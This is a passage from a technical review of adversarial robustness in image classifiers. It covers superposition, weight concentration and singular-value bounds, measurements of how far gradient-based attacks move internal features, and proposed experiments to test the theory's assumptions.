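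Under the review's definition, superposition requires that feature directions overlap and that one decoder can recover every feature to a given accuracy. Neurons that respond to several features are not enough to show superposition, because rotating a set of perpendicular features also produces such neurons. If two sparse features share one dimension, a ReLU decoder can recover both almost perfectly, while a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. This accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, so it does not guarantee accurate recovery under attack.

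Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in a real network. Their ResNet18 results suggest that robust training reduces superposition, but do not show that reducing superposition would make the network robust.

### When a few directions dominate the weights

A network can also become fragile when its weights concentrate in a few neurons or directions. Engineers often encourage this because it lets them delete the rest of the network and save computation. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) study how this concentration affects robustness in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*.

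A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors along different perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and the largest one limits how much the layer can lengthen an attack. If a layer has 100 singular values of 1, their squares add up to 100. Four equal singular values with the same sum of squares would each be 5, so the layer could make an attack five times longer. Two such layers in a row could make it 25 times longer if their strongest directions line up.

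For a layer with N inputs and N outputs, let e be the share of the sum of the singular values that lies outside the largest r. Barsbey and colleagues prove that

largest singular value ≥ √((1 − N·e²)/r) · ‖W‖_F,

where ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. In the example, N = 100, r = 4, e = 0 and ‖W‖_F = 10, and the bound gives exactly 5. Their main theorem is an upper bound instead, and it is looser. For the same layer it gives 25, although the largest singular value can never exceed ‖W‖_F, which is 10.

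Multiplying the layers' upper bounds and correcting for how well the strongest directions of neighbouring layers align gives a bound for the whole network. This bound, L, is an upper limit on how much the network can lengthen a perturbation before the readout. With two classes and the logistic loss, the adversarial risk is then at most the standard risk plus ε·L·‖c‖, where ε is the maximum length of the perturbation and c contains the readout weights. In small networks trained on MNIST, the bound was about ten times too large, but its correlation with the actual increase in loss was 0.947.

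A neuron whose absolute weights have an unusually large sum is the equivalent of a dominant singular value, and it matters most for ℓ∞ attacks. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on photographs of house numbers, with a penalty that concentrates the weights in a few neurons. At the strongest penalty, accuracy under attack fell from 38.4% to 8.3%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 87.5%. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 38.3% to 11.1%, but ordinary accuracy also fell by 9 percentage points. Mild penalties did little harm in either case, and in some other networks they slightly improved robustness.

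In a network with one hidden layer, the attacks aligned with the singular directions with the largest singular values, as the theory predicts. Concentrating the weights also made it easier to find a single perturbation that fools the network on many images. Making all the weights larger increased vulnerability to ordinary attacks but did not make such a perturbation easier to find.

Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall, but those with concentrated weights remained more vulnerable than the others. When Barsbey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, froze its features and fitted a new linear readout to CIFAR-10, robustness again fell as the features became more compressible. They trained the readout without adversarial training, so the experiment does not show how much robustness a more robust readout could recover.

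These findings seem to conflict with the theory of hidden directions, in which the first layer should put all its weight on a few directions. With one hidden direction, the ideal layer has N neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and point along or against that direction. Its only nonzero singular value is √N, so it is as concentrated as a layer can be. The two-stage defence is still safe because it limits the length of the readout weights to r_a/√N, which cancels the √N. Concentration is harmful when the readout has no such limit, or when the dominant directions respond to fragile patterns in the input.

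### How far do attacks move the features?

Accuracy under attack does not show what happens inside a network. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured how far attacks move the features that enter the readout. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three had standard training, and the others had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets:

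- The sign attack changes every pixel by the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss.
- The ℓ2 attack follows the gradient for a fixed Euclidean distance.
- The scaled attack also follows the gradient, but stops when the most affected pixel has changed by the full budget. The paper calls it the ℓ∞ attack, although the sign attack uses an ℓ∞ limit more fully.

Displacement is the average distance an attack moves an image's features, divided by the typical distance between the features of two unattacked images. Ismalej and colleagues computed it after compressing the features to three dimensions. The table gives results at the largest perturbation budget, with displacement measured under the sign attack.

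| Training | No attack | Own attack | Sign attack | ℓ2 attack | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.3% | – | 3.8% | 9.2% | 0.41 |
| Sign attack | 85.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 38.9% | 0.21 |
| ℓ2 attack | 89.7% | 49.9% | 48.5% | 49.9% | about 0.25 |
| Scaled attack | 91.4% | 74.1% | 19.2% | 24.8% | 0.30 |

Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and feature stability can rank defences in opposite ways. Of the three defences, training with the scaled attack gives the highest accuracy when each network is tested against its own attack, but the least stable features. Most of this disagreement arises because the attacks differ in strength. At this budget, the scaled attack changed images by an average Euclidean length of only 0.64, compared with 1.50 for the ℓ2 attack and 2.63 for the sign attack. When every network faces the sign attack, accuracy and feature displacement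 give the same ranking.

Another measure, the share of attacked images whose original is still among their ten nearest neighbours, depends heavily on the compression to three dimensions. For standard networks under the sign attack at the second-largest budget, this share was 25% in three dimensions but 87% in the original 64. The results also cover only small networks, one simple dataset and single-step attacks.

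Displacement includes movement in directions that don't affect the readout. Under the two-stage defence, an attacker can always move a hidden coordinate by ε, so the readout must tolerate shifts of that size. A more informative measure would compare how far an attack moves the features along the directions the readout uses with how far apart the classes are along those directions.

### Which assumptions hold, and how to test them

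The evidence most clearly contradicts the assumption that an attack of length ε moves each feature by at most ε. In a deep layer, the ball of allowed attacks on the image becomes approximately an ellipsoid, and in networks with concentrated weights a few of its axes are much longer than the rest. The theorem about hidden directions requires a ball, for the same reason that it fails after whitening. One can test whether the ellipsoid is close to a ball by computing, for many images, how each feature responds to each pixel, and finding the singular values of each resulting matrix. If they are nearly equal along the directions that the readout uses, the theorem may still apply approximately with a larger attack budget.

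It is less clear whether real layers have enough dimensions to represent every direction on which the label depends. Stevinson and colleagues note that ResNet18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 features, so the class directions cannot all be at right angles. Overlap alone does not contradict the theory, in which thousands of neurons may share a few hidden dimensions. The theory fails if the layer has lost directions on which the label depends, and nobody has counted those directions in a large network. The transformers that kept 95% of their variance in 29 of 384 dimensions do have low-dimensional features, but a direction with little variance can still affect the label, as in the earlier example with the label 0.1a + 10b.

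None of these studies tests the independence assumption. To test it, one could estimate which feature directions matter for the label by averaging the gradients of the class scores over many inputs, much like the gradient method that Bruna and Hsu describe for finding hidden directions. One could then train a model to predict the coordinates along those directions from the remaining coordinates. If the model did better than chance on new images, the assumption would be false for that layer.

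One could test the theorem's conclusion directly by freezing a network's features and training two readouts against ℓ2 attacks on the image, one using only the estimated directions and the other using all the features. If the second were clearly more robust on new images, the estimated directions would not be enough. Repeating the test at different widths would show whether superposition limits what a robust readout can achieve. The ResNet-50 classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 would suit this experiment, because their average overlap ranges from 0.60 to 0.12 while their ordinary accuracy stays between 94.5% and 97.2%.
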